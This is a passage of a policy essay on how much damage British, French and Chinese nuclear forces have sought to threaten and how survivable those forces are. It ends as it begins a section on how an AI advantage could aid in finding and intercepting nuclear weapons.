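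In December 1978 Owen proposed a far lower figure, one million deaths, which he thought would be more than adequate. He doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for "the limited prize of an attack on Britain alone". Quinlan replied that the Duff-Mason options were in effect ten times as destructive. He argued that the Soviet Union's loss of 20 million people in the Second World War indicated the scale on which Britain had to think. He also warned that allies and adversaries would compare a much lower British standard with the French one.

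The war dead are weak evidence for Quinlan's position because the Soviet Union lost them while fighting for its existence after Germany invaded. They show how much a country can endure when it has little choice, but Britain needed to know how much damage the Soviet Union would accept in exchange for Britain. Owen asked that question, which was the better one for an attack on Britain alone. His figure seems less likely to be enough if the Soviet Union was already fighting for control of Europe and had much more to gain or lose.

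Callaghan, Healey, Owen and the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, met in December 1978 and found all the options "unnecessarily exacting". They thought that being able to destroy fewer than ten cities, not including Moscow, might be enough. They lost office in May 1979, and Margaret Thatcher's government chose Trident.

### What memorandum 80/23 told the public

The government announced the purchase in July 1980 and explained it in the Ministry of Defence's *The Future United Kingdom Strategic Nuclear Deterrent Force* (1980), usually known as memorandum 80/23, which Quinlan drafted. The government refused to name its targets or define the minimum damage it needed to threaten, but it disclosed that it saw deterrence as posing a potential threat to "key aspects of Soviet state power". Ainslie interprets this phrase as a signal that Britain would not target cities as such. The phrase was broad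 enough to cover both the bunkers of Option 1 and Moscow itself.

The memorandum described deterrence as confronting an aggressor with a risk greater than any advantage it could hope to gain. On that reasoning, Britain could threaten a smaller penalty than the United States because an aggressor had less to gain from Britain alone. *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan* (Skeffington and Stirrup, 2026) attributes the same view to the memorandum's author, that a state can make up for its lack of firepower if it can inflict losses the adversary would find unacceptable given its specific aim.

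But the government also set a minimum. It did not believe Britain could rely on a force that was unlikely to hit key targets, that could make only a very small number of strikes, or that Soviet leaders could expect to keep away from large areas of key importance. A near-perfect first strike would leave Britain with such a force, even if a few warheads got through.

This contradicts Gallois's belief that even a small chance of retaliation might be enough. It is also hard to reconcile with Quinlan's view, as Skeffington and Stirrup summarize it, that a state facing a threat to its existence should show its adversary at least a modest chance of unacceptable retaliation. The government had a reason to set a high minimum in 1980, since it was asking for up to five billion pounds for a new force.

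Survivability and Soviet defences both influenced Britain's choice of Trident. The government expected Soviet progress against missiles and submarines to erode Polaris's advantage. Trident's longer range would give the submarines more ocean to hide in, and its separately targetable warheads would help against interceptors. Cruise missiles, which Owen favoured, were weaker in both respects. Soviet air defences might become able to shoot them down in large numbers, and a submarine firing them through its torpedo tubes would need hours to launch a comparable attack, giving the enemy time to close in. The Ministry of Defence estimated that 11 submarines with 80 cruise missiles each would be a less certain deterrent than five with 16 Trident missiles each. The cruise missile force would also cost at least a third more to buy and about twice as much to run.

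### Whether the requirement or the weapon came first

Quinlan later wrote that logic suggested deciding how much deterrent Britain needed and then sizing the force to match. In practice, he admitted, planners usually assessed what the existing or planned force could do and then considered "whether that sufficed". He was describing the early years of British planning, but Ainslie thinks the description also fits later decades.

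The choice of Trident supports Ainslie. An internal navy review concluded in 1977 that Trident C4 was the best successor to Polaris, before Duff's group started work on what the successor had to do. Officials then kept Duff's report from Owen and Healey for six months, partly so that they could read it together with the study of weapons and partly because it accepted options that did not target Moscow. Sir Douglas Wass of the Treasury had pointed out that this called Chevaline into question. During the delay, Callaghan approved another year of funding for Chevaline.

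Officials were just as flexible about bunkers. In 1979 they recommended Trident C4 partly because it could attack the bunkers in Option 1. Richard Mottram, a private secretary at the ministry, complained that his colleagues seemed "mesmerised by criteria option 1", although Duff had judged all the options adequate. By July 1981 the US Navy was moving to a newer missile, Trident D5, and Mason was arguing that C4 was not accurate enough for bunkers because it would need four warheads for each one, while D5 would need one. Britain bought D5, mainly to have the same missile as the Americans. Mason also noted that ministers had never specifically considered whether the various criteria were adequate. Option 1 had been an argument for five submarines, because five could keep two at sea, but Britain built four.

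Some evidence suggests otherwise. The intelligence committee produced its figures of five and 20 cities before Britain agreed to buy Polaris, so it did not derive them from the submarines' performance, although the figures may have lasted partly because they matched that performance well. The clearest exception to Quinlan's rule is Chevaline. When Britain could no longer be sure that Polaris would destroy Moscow, it spent heavily on Chevaline to restore that ability, though it could have settled permanently for the other cities it was already targeting. Even then, the main argument ministers heard for keeping the Moscow criterion was that if Britain dropped it, others would find out and the whole force would lose credibility.

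On balance, Quinlan's observation holds, and it makes the British figures poor evidence of how much damage deters. If an attacker with an AI advantage reduced the number of warheads Britain could deliver, a British government might well lower the level of damage it required, as it did in 1976, but that lower level might not deter the attacker.

### The French equivalence criterion

In France, the president set the target and the force grew towards it. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle spoke of being able to destroy 20 Russian cities by the following year and to threaten about 65 per cent of Soviet "potential" by 1965. That December he told his planners to aim to cut the Soviet economy by about half. In 1962 he said that France would soon be able to kill 20 million people, and in 1963 he expected that figure to reach 40 to 50 million by 1971. He made most of these statements in private, and referred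 publicly only to millions and millions of deaths.

The figure for 1971 was close to the population of France, probably by design. De Gaulle told his ministers in January 1963 that the force would make it possible "to kill as many Russians as there are French", and that the Soviet Union would then certainly not attack. French strategists called this equivalence. They reasoned that war would threaten France's existence, so the Soviet Union had to stand to lose the equivalent of France in people, economic strength or even territory. Planners seem to have had 20 to 40 cities in mind. They may have based this on an estimate that about 30 thermonuclear weapons could destroy France, though early American and British plans used similar numbers of cities.

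Equivalence is simple, but it bases the required threat on France's population, which doesn't measure what an attacker would gain. Gallois's theory compares the attacker's losses with those gains. Under equivalence, a country with a tenth of France's population would have to threaten only a tenth as many deaths, even if an attacker wanted its territory just as much. For France, the criterion probably set the threat higher than necessary, because it is hard to see what the Soviet Union could have gained from a ruined France that was worth 50 million Soviet deaths.

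In the mid-1970s French planners began to consider targets other than the Soviet population. General Méry said in 1977 that some important Soviet economic assets were in thinly populated areas. Officials worried that the Soviet Union might protect its citizens with shelters and interceptors, and a parliamentary report in 1980 added that Soviet leaders might not care enough about their population to be deterred by a threat to it. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing later said that he had refused on moral grounds to set a target as a percentage of the Soviet population. His instructions were to destroy 40 per cent of the Soviet economy west of the Urals and to disorganise the country's leadership. At about the same time, Duff's group in London was considering the leadership's bunkers as targets.

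It is unclear how much the plans changed. By 1980 French officials no longer mentioned population as a target but still mentioned cities. After he left office, Giscard said that France had designed its force to reach a population about as large as its own.

By then the French called their standard for the size of their force "sufficiency", meaning that the arsenal need only be large enough to inflict unacceptable damage, whatever others possessed. France did not plan to attack Soviet nuclear forces, so it did not need more warheads when the Soviet Union built more missiles, though it did when the Soviet Union built more interceptors. In the 1970s France developed missiles with several warheads each, and its planners judged that one submarine carrying 96 warheads could degrade the Soviet defences. France's requirement also depended on how well the Soviet Union could find French submarines.

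### How close France came to the American standard

The first French force was far too small for de Gaulle's targets. The table shows how it grew. The last column is in equivalent megatons, because one large explosion destroys less than several small ones with the same total yield. The area damaged by blast grows roughly as the yield to the power of two-thirds, so n warheads of Y megatons each count as n × Y^(2/3) equivalent megatons.

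| Year | Bombs on aircraft | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Total yield (megatons) | Equivalent megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1966 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 1974 | 36 | 18 | 32 | 20.9 | 31 |
| 1981 | 36 | 18 | 64 | 84.2 | 88 |

The total yield quadrupled between 1974 and 1981, mainly because France replaced its missile warheads with one-megaton ones and put more submarines into service. Destructive power almost tripled over the same period.

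The usual standard for such a force is assured destruction, which McNamara adopted for the United States in the 1960s. It required the United States to be able to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. McNamara's staff expressed that damage as a share of the Soviet population and industry. Destroying 30 per cent of the population and 75 per cent of the industry would take about 400 equivalent megatons. Under a less demanding calculation in 1966, the United States would have to destroy 100 cities containing 22.5 per cent of the population and 52.4 per cent of industrial production.

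France had less than a quarter of the 400 equivalent megatons in 1981. But the first warheads in such an attack do the most harm, because planners aim them at the biggest cities. An American analyst estimated in 1974 how much of the Soviet Union an attacker could reach with one-megaton warheads:

| Cities attacked | Warheads needed | Inhabitants | Share of population | Share of industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
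| 10 main cities | 31 | 21 million | 8.8% | 25% |
| 30 main cities | about 60 | 37 million | 15.4% | 25–40% |
| 50 main cities | 85 | 46 million | 19.1% | 40–50% |

In 1981 France had 82 one-megaton warheads and 36 smaller bombs, enough for the 50 cities. This arsenal brought France close to the less demanding American calculation. Together, the cities had almost as many inhabitants as France. The strategist Lucien Poirier estimated that in 1970 France had an even chance of killing 14 to 18 million people, well below de Gaulle's figure of 40 to 50 million.

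The comparison overstates the damage France could have inflicted in two ways. It counts everyone in the 50 cities as dead, although some would have survived. More importantly, it counts every warhead that France had, whereas McNamara's criterion counted only what would be left after a surprise attack. If the Soviet Union had destroyed the bombers, the silos and the submarines in port, France would have had two submarines at sea with 32 one-megaton warheads, just enough for the ten main cities and their 21 million inhabitants. It would have fallen far short of both criteria. The attack would have destroyed almost three-quarters of France's warheads but reduced the number of people it could threaten by only a little more than half.

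### Britain's decisions in 2021 and 2025

In 2010 Britain planned to lower the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, quotes the government as saying that the security environment had changed, including "the developing range of technological and doctrinal threats". Better interceptors and better ways of finding submarines would both be technological threats, but the government named neither in that sentence.

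More warheads are a sensible response to interceptors, because Britain could load more of them onto each submarine's missiles and give the defences more to stop. They would do little against submarine hunting, because they would be lost with the submarine. So if the government had a military reason for raising the ceiling, missile defence is more likely than submarine hunting. The higher ceiling does not itself mean more warheads, and Kristensen and Korda's estimate for January 2026 was still 225.

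The 2025 Strategic Defence Review did not publicly change how much damage Britain wants to be able to inflict. According to the government's policy summary, *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, the force exists to deter the most extreme threats to Britain and its NATO allies. The government's "triple-lock" commits it to four new submarines, continuous patrols and future upgrades. These commitments concern the force's survival and reliability more than the amount of destruction it could cause. If Bondi was right that protecting Germany takes a bigger threat than protecting Britain, the promise to allies matters more for the size of the force than the triple-lock does.

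After Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in the 1990s, it gave its submarines the job of carrying out smaller nuclear strikes. Sir David Omand, then a senior defence official, recalls in Policy Exchange's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* that the only workable way to keep the option was to put a low-yield warhead on one of a submarine's Trident missiles. Britain's planned F-35A aircraft would provide smaller strikes using bombs under American control.

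### Macron's larger arsenal

The French increase of March 2026 was the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. The president explained it much more fully than the British government had explained its own decision. Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, gave four reasons: improvements in competitors' defences, the emergence of regional powers, the possibility that adversaries would coordinate, and the risks of proliferation. Elsewhere in the speech he pointed to Russia and China's increasingly sophisticated defences and to Golden Dome, the American missile defence project. He also said that France's newest submarine warhead was optimised to penetrate all defences.

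He did not give survivability as a reason for adding warheads. He raised it only when describing his plan to disperse nuclear aircraft to allied countries, which he compared to submarines disappearing into the ocean and expected to complicate an adversary's calculations. He praised France's submarines for their stealth and expressed no worry about them. France's declared concern is therefore interception. The next submarine, *L'Invincible*, should go to sea in 2036. Until the new class arrives, France will have the same four submarines in which to hide its larger arsenal.

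Macron presented the increase as consistent with sufficiency, arguing that France did not need an arsenal as large as its adversaries' and would not enter an arms race. The French defence ministry also describes the fundamentals of the doctrine as unchanged. But Macron promised greater damage than the older doctrine required. The 1972 White Paper on defence called for a risk out of proportion to the stake, whereas Macron wants any state, however vast, and any combination of adversaries to be certain of damage from which they would not recover.

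This standard keeps de Gaulle's idea of a mortal wound but no longer weighs the damage against what is at stake. Threatening two large states at once would take more warheads than threatening either alone, so the mention of combined adversaries could justify a larger force even without better interceptors. The European side of the policy is older. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) notes that it has been French doctrine since 1972 that events abroad can affect the country's vital interests.

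Because the size of the arsenal is now secret, outsiders will not be able to check whether it is large enough to keep such a demanding promise.

### The criteria in today's warheads

A rough conversion shows how much these requirements differ. One of today's 100-kiloton British warheads is equal to 0.22 equivalent megatons, so matching a one-megaton warhead takes between four and five of them. The British rows below use JIGSAW's 1959 allocation of four one-megaton warheads for Moscow, two for Leningrad and one for any other city. Leningrad had about four million inhabitants in 1978, so killing 40 per cent of them would have exceeded Owen's figure.

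| Requirement | One-megaton warheads | 100-kiloton warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's million deaths (Leningrad alone) | 2 | 9 |
| Duff-Mason Option 2 | 8 | 37 |
| Five largest cities, 1962 | 9 | 42 |
| 15 cities | 19 | 88 |
| 40 cities, 1959 | 44 | 204 |
| 50 cities, within French reach in 1981 | 85 | 395 |

All of these numbers are for warheads that explode on their targets. The 40 or so on one British submarine would be enough for Option 2 and almost enough for the five cities, if the submarine survived and every warhead worked and got past the defences. If ten arrived, Britain could meet only Owen's requirement.

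## China's small force and its reliance on an enemy's uncertainty

Britain and France each decided how much damage they had to threaten, then tried to keep at least one submarine safe enough to inflict it. China announced no such figure. For almost half a century after its first nuclear test, in October 1964, it kept a force so small and so slow to fire that an enemy who knew where every weapon was could probably have destroyed them all in a surprise attack. Chinese leaders relied on the enemy never being sure it had located every weapon.

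### A few weapons, mostly in storage

Mao Zedong called nuclear weapons "paper tigers" and said that China might produce a few atomic bombs but did not intend to use them. Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that in the long run China's nuclear weapons were just symbolic. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, wanted China to have *qima de huanji shouduan* if it came under nuclear attack. The American arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis took the title of *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* from one translation of this phrase. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang (2013) translates it as "the rudimentary means of counter strike" and thinks it shows that Nie expected retaliation to be possible but not certain.

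Lewis argues that Chinese leaders believed the size, configuration and readiness of a nuclear force made little difference to deterrence. If so, they had no reason to match the superpowers or to keep missiles ready to fire. Immediately after the 1964 test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise also removed the need for weapons that could find and destroy an enemy's missiles, and for smaller battlefield weapons.

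China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, under central control. Saunders (2021), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described a doctrine under which surviving units had to retaliate but might take days or weeks to do so. Chinese leaders accepted a more vulnerable force because this arrangement made an accidental or unauthorised launch much less likely.

Wu pieces together the procedure from Chinese press reports and military books. In peacetime the mobile missiles sat in underground shelters. If leaders saw signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, the launch units would drive to hidden sites and camouflage themselves. Once ordered, they would move to a launch site surveyed in advance, fit the warhead and fire. They could also wait out the attack underground and then roll the missiles out. A unit with the DF-21, a medium-range missile, needed six vehicles, including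 separate trucks for power, aiming and fire control. When a satellite was due overhead, the convoy stopped and hid.

This procedure had several weak points. An enemy could block the tunnel entrances or destroy the surveyed sites the missiles needed for launch. An attack without warning would catch the missiles in their shelters and the warheads in their depots.

China's missiles improved slowly. The first, the DF-2A of 1966, could reach American bases in Japan, but its crew had to fire it within hours of fuelling. The DF-3 followed in 1971, with about twice the range. In 1981 China deployed the DF-5, its first missile able to reach the continental United States, but ten years later only four were operational in silos. China fielded its first solid-fuelled, road-mobile long-range missile, the DF-31, only in 2007. Its first missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol.

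The number of warheads also grew slowly until about 2020, although the estimates do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Estimated warheads | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | About 75 | Whole arsenal |
| Early 2000s | About 80 | Warheads assigned to land-based missiles |
| 2011 | About 240 | Whole arsenal |
| Late 2019 | 290, or "low 200s" | FAS estimate of the whole arsenal; Pentagon estimate of operational warheads |
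| January 2024 | About 500 | Whole arsenal, including 60 for weapons not yet in service |
| January 2026 | 620 | Whole arsenal |

The figure of 80 comes from Lewis's dissertation, also called *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*. Much of the apparent jump to 240 comes from a different way of counting. Some analysts claimed at the time that China had thousands of warheads hidden in tunnels. Wu checked this claim against estimates of China's nuclear material. China had about 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each, or fewer if it held some in reserve. He concluded that 200 to 300 was realistic.

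### Doubt in place of assured retaliation

Wu calls the basis of this posture first-strike uncertainty. The political scientist Devin Hagerty had used the term for an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of its victim's nuclear weapons before the victim retaliated. Wu treats it as the probability that an attacker who strikes first will suffer retaliation, which is the p in Gallois's inequality. Wu's question for China, "how uncertain is enough?", is a variation on the question American planners asked in the Cold War about how much was enough.

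In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could disarm China, which would put the chance of Chinese retaliation at about zero. Wu objects that they assumed perfect American intelligence. Avery Goldstein had argued that uncertainty was enough to deter, but Wu thinks the chance of retaliation might be too small to matter. He puts the chance needed to deter somewhere between zero and 100 per cent and does not try to calculate it.

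By assured retaliation, Wu means that some weapons would survive and be used even after a surprise attack, with no early warning and the force at its ordinary level of readiness. He lists four ways to achieve it:

- build so many weapons that some are bound to survive
- keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea
- keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning
- keep mobile missiles moving at random

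Britain and France chose submarines. China met none of the four conditions when Wu was writing. Its submarines were noisy, and its mobile missiles normally stayed in their garrisons.

Secrecy therefore gave China's missiles some of the protection that a quiet submarine gave Britain's. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties, and anyone can find those silos on Google Earth. In Wu's account, China believed that disclosing the locations of its own silos would weaken deterrence. The Gulf War of 1991 seemed to show how well hiding could work. Coalition forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraqi Scud missiles, but there was no evidence that they had destroyed a mobile launcher. Wu warns against relying on that example, because the United States puts far more peacetime effort into watching Chinese missiles than it put into watching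 Iraqi ones.

China also had a smaller audience to convince. Denis Healey, the British minister who later questioned the Moscow criterion, said that an American threat to retaliate would deter the Russians if it was 5 per cent credible, but that the European allies would not feel safe until it was 95 per cent credible. British governments had to persuade voters and NATO allies that their force would work. China had made no nuclear promises to allies and did not publicly debate its force, so it could rely on a threat with credibility closer to Healey's 5 per cent.

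Wu tries to locate the threshold by asking when governments started to believe in the Chinese deterrent. According to a summary of the same article, he finds that the United States and the Soviet Union began to credit China with some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the DF-3. The bombs and missiles China already had in 1969 had not stopped the Soviet Union from making nuclear threats. Chinese leaders were not confident in their deterrent until the mid-1980s, when their missile troops became able to launch without outside help. For about a decade, foreign governments had more confidence in the Chinese force than China's own leaders did. They could see the missiles but could not tell whether the crews were able to fire them, so they assumed they could.

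Wu thinks this gap in perception makes war less likely, because each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate and knows the weaknesses of its own forces. But this effect depends on the stronger side continuing to assume the worst. If better intelligence gave it an accurate picture of a weak force, the gap would close, to the attacker's advantage.

### How vulnerable the force was

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's chances of retaliating against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in any of the three cases. China was especially vulnerable in 2000, before it had the DF-31 missile. By 2010 it had the missile but still could not be confident of landing even one warhead on the United States.

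A calculation with invented odds shows how a force this vulnerable can still leave an attacker in doubt. If the United States had aimed two warheads at each of China's four DF-5 silos in 1991, and each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, each silo would have had a 4 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survived would have been about 15 per cent. If American planners also thought there was a one-in-four chance that China had a fifth missile they had not found, that possibility would have added more to their doubt than the four known silos did, raising the chance of retaliation to 36 per cent.

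Readiness matters as much for mobile missiles. Ten of them in a single tunnel complex are one target, and an attacker that knows the location might destroy or trap them all. If they have dispersed, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives. The Chinese posture therefore relied heavily on having days of warning, which an enemy planning a surprise attack would try not to give.

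The results of such a model depend on inputs that nobody outside the two militaries knows well, such as missile accuracy and how many launchers American intelligence has found. *The Case for Campaign Analysis* (Tecott and Halterman 2021) replicates and extends Wu's analysis. It recommends entering a range of values for each uncertain input and carrying the whole range through to the result, to show how much the outcome could vary. The range of outcomes matters more than the average here because China was counting on the attacker being unable to narrow it.

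Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low. The model supports part of this. For decades China had a force that might not have been able to retaliate, and its leaders did not take obvious steps to improve the odds, such as putting missiles on alert. But the model cannot show whether they thought the force was good enough or simply had nothing better. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, argue that Chinese leaders wanted the fewest weapons that could threaten a credible second strike. On this reading, China had achieved only uncertainty but was seeking assured retaliation. As Fravel and Medeiros also point out, China went for decades without a detailed plan for using its nuclear forces, so its leaders may never have settled the question.

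China started work on a missile submarine in the late 1950s, which suggests that it wanted a more secure force from early on. Wu accepts this and argues only that leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability when they had to choose. The record shows that they could tolerate uncertainty, but not that they preferred it.

It also does not show that a low chance of retaliation deterred anyone. In 2000 the United States had little to gain by launching a nuclear attack on China, so almost any risk would have been too much. The threatened damage was also small. In the five-missile example, the expected loss was less than half a city if each missile carried one warhead. By Gallois's rule, a threat this small could protect China only while the stake was low, and a war over Taiwan would raise the stake.

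### Silos, submarines and early warning

In 2020 Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese senior colonel, told a closed meeting that, by some US assessments, only one Chinese warhead would survive an American first strike and reach the United States, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. He said China had spent 20 years making such a strike more uncertain for the attacker. But Wang also claimed that China's security was now guaranteed even in the worst case, a much higher standard than Nie had set, as Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

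The following year, researchers found three fields of new silos in northern and western China, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos, which together have more than 300 silos. If China filled them with missiles, an attacker would have far more targets to hit. Aiming two warheads at each silo would use more than 600 of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed, leaving fewer for attacking mobile missiles. The fields are also beyond the range of American conventional missiles, so destroying them would probably require nuclear weapons.

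The silos break with China's habit of concealment, since anyone with satellite pictures can find them. But outsiders do not know how many will hold missiles or how many warheads each missile will carry. An attacker would know where to aim but might waste many of its warheads on empty silos.

China has also worked on the other routes to assured retaliation that Wu lists. It has more road-mobile missiles than before and six missile submarines, with a quieter class in development. At its September 2025 military parade, it showed land, sea and air nuclear weapons together for the first time, according to CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). It now also has large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles. The Pentagon thinks these are meant to let China fire back before the first enemy warhead explodes.

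Launching on warning would save the missiles in silos, but leaders would have only minutes to decide instead of the days or weeks the old posture allowed, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A common safeguard is to wait until two different kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a radar, detect the same attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors, and optimism that AI can recognise false alarms, could undermine this independent check.

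Estimates of how much China's stockpile has grown depend partly on whose count is used. The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025, puts the stockpile in the "low 200s" around 2020 and the "low 600s" through 2024 (quoted in Erickson, 2025). By that count, it almost tripled in about four years. The Federation of American Scientists counted 290 warheads in late 2019, and growth from that number to the low 600s is slightly more than a doubling. Its article *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report* (2020) suggests that the Pentagon's figure was lower because it covered only "operational" warheads, which might leave out those for weapons not yet in service. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) puts the stockpile at about 500 at the beginning of that year.

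The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, even though it reports that production has slowed. These claims are compatible because China added about 100 warheads a year as its stockpile grew from the low 200s to the low 600s, but would need to add only about 76 a year to go from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, calls the Pentagon's 2025 report "even more dire" than earlier ones and notes that it gives no figure for 2025. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, attributes the shorter nuclear section to a new format that focuses on new information.

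China's official language has changed much less than its forces. In its 2019 defence white paper, China kept its no-first-use promise and said it held its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level required for national security. In 2022 President Xi Jinping called for a strong system of strategic deterrence, without announcing a new strategy. More recently, CGSR notes, China gave its nuclear forces the role of safeguarding "overall global strategic stability" in a paper on arms control. That is a broader purpose than reprisal. China has not said in any of these statements how large its force should be, and its leaders can raise the "minimum level" whenever they think the threat has grown.

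### Why uncertainty stopped being enough

Chinese experts mostly blame the United States. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, describe decades of American work on missile defence, submarine hunting and satellite radar that, whatever its stated purpose, could weaken China's ability to retaliate. They calculate that 64 American interceptors, with four fired at each target, could engage 16 warheads. This would hardly matter against China's whole arsenal, but the interceptors would face only the warheads left after a first strike.

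If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's warheads, its 2011 arsenal of 240 would be reduced to 12, and its current arsenal of 620 to 31. Assuming that all the survivors could reach the United States, US interceptors could engage all 12 in the first case, but at least 15 of the 31 in the second would face no interceptor. A country that once relied on a few surviving warheads may need an arsenal several times larger once its enemy has even a modest defence.

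The other American programmes more directly affect China's ability to hide its weapons. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines must pass through straits where the United States and its allies can place sensors on the seabed. China's newest submarine missile has a range of about 9,700 km, barely enough to hit the north-western United States from waters near Qingdao. Since 1998 the United States has also tried to develop satellite radars that could track moving trucks through cloud and darkness, but it has not yet deployed a working system. Li and Wu argue that whether China's weapons survive depends more on American intelligence than on the number of warheads on either side.

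American policy gave China little reassurance. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts frustrated that the United States would not answer a simple question: "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a review of Chinese writings from 2017 to 2022, found many authors arguing that the military balance that had allowed China a small force was becoming fragile. Wu cautions that publications by Chinese officers express personal opinions, not policy. Still, the writings CNA reviewed describe a danger that the new silos and warning systems would reduce.

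Fear of American weapons does not fully explain the timing or scale of China's buildup, so something else must have changed in the late 2010s. The US interceptor force grew very slowly over two decades. The Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* described the same Chinese worries in 2015 but expected only a modest expansion. Li and Wu's own argument is also a stronger case for better hiding than for hundreds of visible silos.

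One possible explanation is the growing rivalry over Taiwan. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) argues that nuclear and conventional competition between China and the United States have become linked. As China's conventional forces in the region grew stronger, Chinese analysts began to worry that the United States would compensate by threatening limited nuclear strikes, perhaps against an invasion fleet. The 2019 collapse of the treaty banning American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles added to their concern, because it allowed the United States to place such missiles in Asia.

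In a less defensive version of this explanation, China could threaten limited nuclear first use to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. USCC's *China’s Nuclear Forces* (2021), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, suggested that the build-up was large enough to support such use. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, thinks it more likely that China wants to avoid American coercion over the island. Almost the same force would serve both purposes. If China were confident that it could retaliate, it would be harder to coerce and might also feel freer to attack Taiwan with conventional weapons. China's DF-26, an accurate regional missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, would suit limited strikes. Chinese sources contain little direct discussion of using the arsenal to shield an invasion, but a secretive government might not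 publish such a plan.

Nothing suggests that China could soon disarm the United States. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have far fewer than the 3,700 in the American stockpile, and it would have to find the submarines that carry many of the American warheads.

Status and institutional momentum may explain why China has continued to build noisy submarines, given its bombers a nuclear role and fielded more liquid-fuelled DF-5 missiles, though these weapons add little to survival. Great powers are expected to have a full set of delivery systems, and armed services like to have a share of the nuclear mission. Writing before the current build-up, Lewis described the modernisation of China's missiles and submarines as the result of a decades-old plan to acquire what the other nuclear powers had. This fits the submarines well but does not explain the sudden growth in warheads, since Lewis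 was describing new delivery systems at a time when China had added few warheads.

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) considers politics and domestic decision-making as well as military technology. He writes that Chinese officials increasingly insist that China and the United States must stabilise their political relationship before they address nuclear issues. If China's leaders see the arsenal partly as a way to make Washington treat China with more respect, no technical promise about interceptors would be enough to stop the build-up.

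The most convincing explanation is that China wanted to be surer it could retaliate, and that rivalry with the United States over Taiwan made this more urgent. This explains the silos, the mobile missiles and the early warning system without assuming a secret change of strategy. It is less certain that this was China's only aim, because a force built for security can later serve other purposes.

Uncertainty might have been enough to deter the United States even though China changed course. By Healey's rule, it could have done so and still been far too little to reassure Beijing. Chinese leaders could count and camouflage their missiles, but they could not tell how many the Americans had found. If the United States had become able to track every Chinese missile truck, China's force would have stayed the same, and its leaders might not have known that they had lost their deterrent.

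## What an AI lead could add to finding and intercepting nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were becoming easier to destroy before the recent advances in AI, mainly because missiles had become far more accurate. In 2006 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a US first strike on Russia, which they chose as the hardest case. Cold War analysts had used the same models to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. Lieber and Press (2016) recalled in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that, in their 2006 analysis, the models suggested the United States could destroy even Russia's large arsenal.

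The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarizes its two authors' 2017 research, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Assuming each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attack with two warheads on each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact at the 1985 rate and about two at the 2017 rate. The improvement came from better missile guidance and more precise measurement of the submarines' own positions.

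The two authors were more cautious about hidden weapons. They argued that satellites, drones and faster data processing were making weapons harder to hide, but accepted that mobile forces were still very hard to find. They also thought many countries could greatly improve their forces' chances of survival, given enough time and motivation.

Navies can sometimes follow submarines too, as the US Navy did during the Cold War. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed, then sent aircraft and attack submarines to narrow down their positions. When longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home in the 1980s, the Navy towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet communication lines. Pimpale's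 *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet at the time as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

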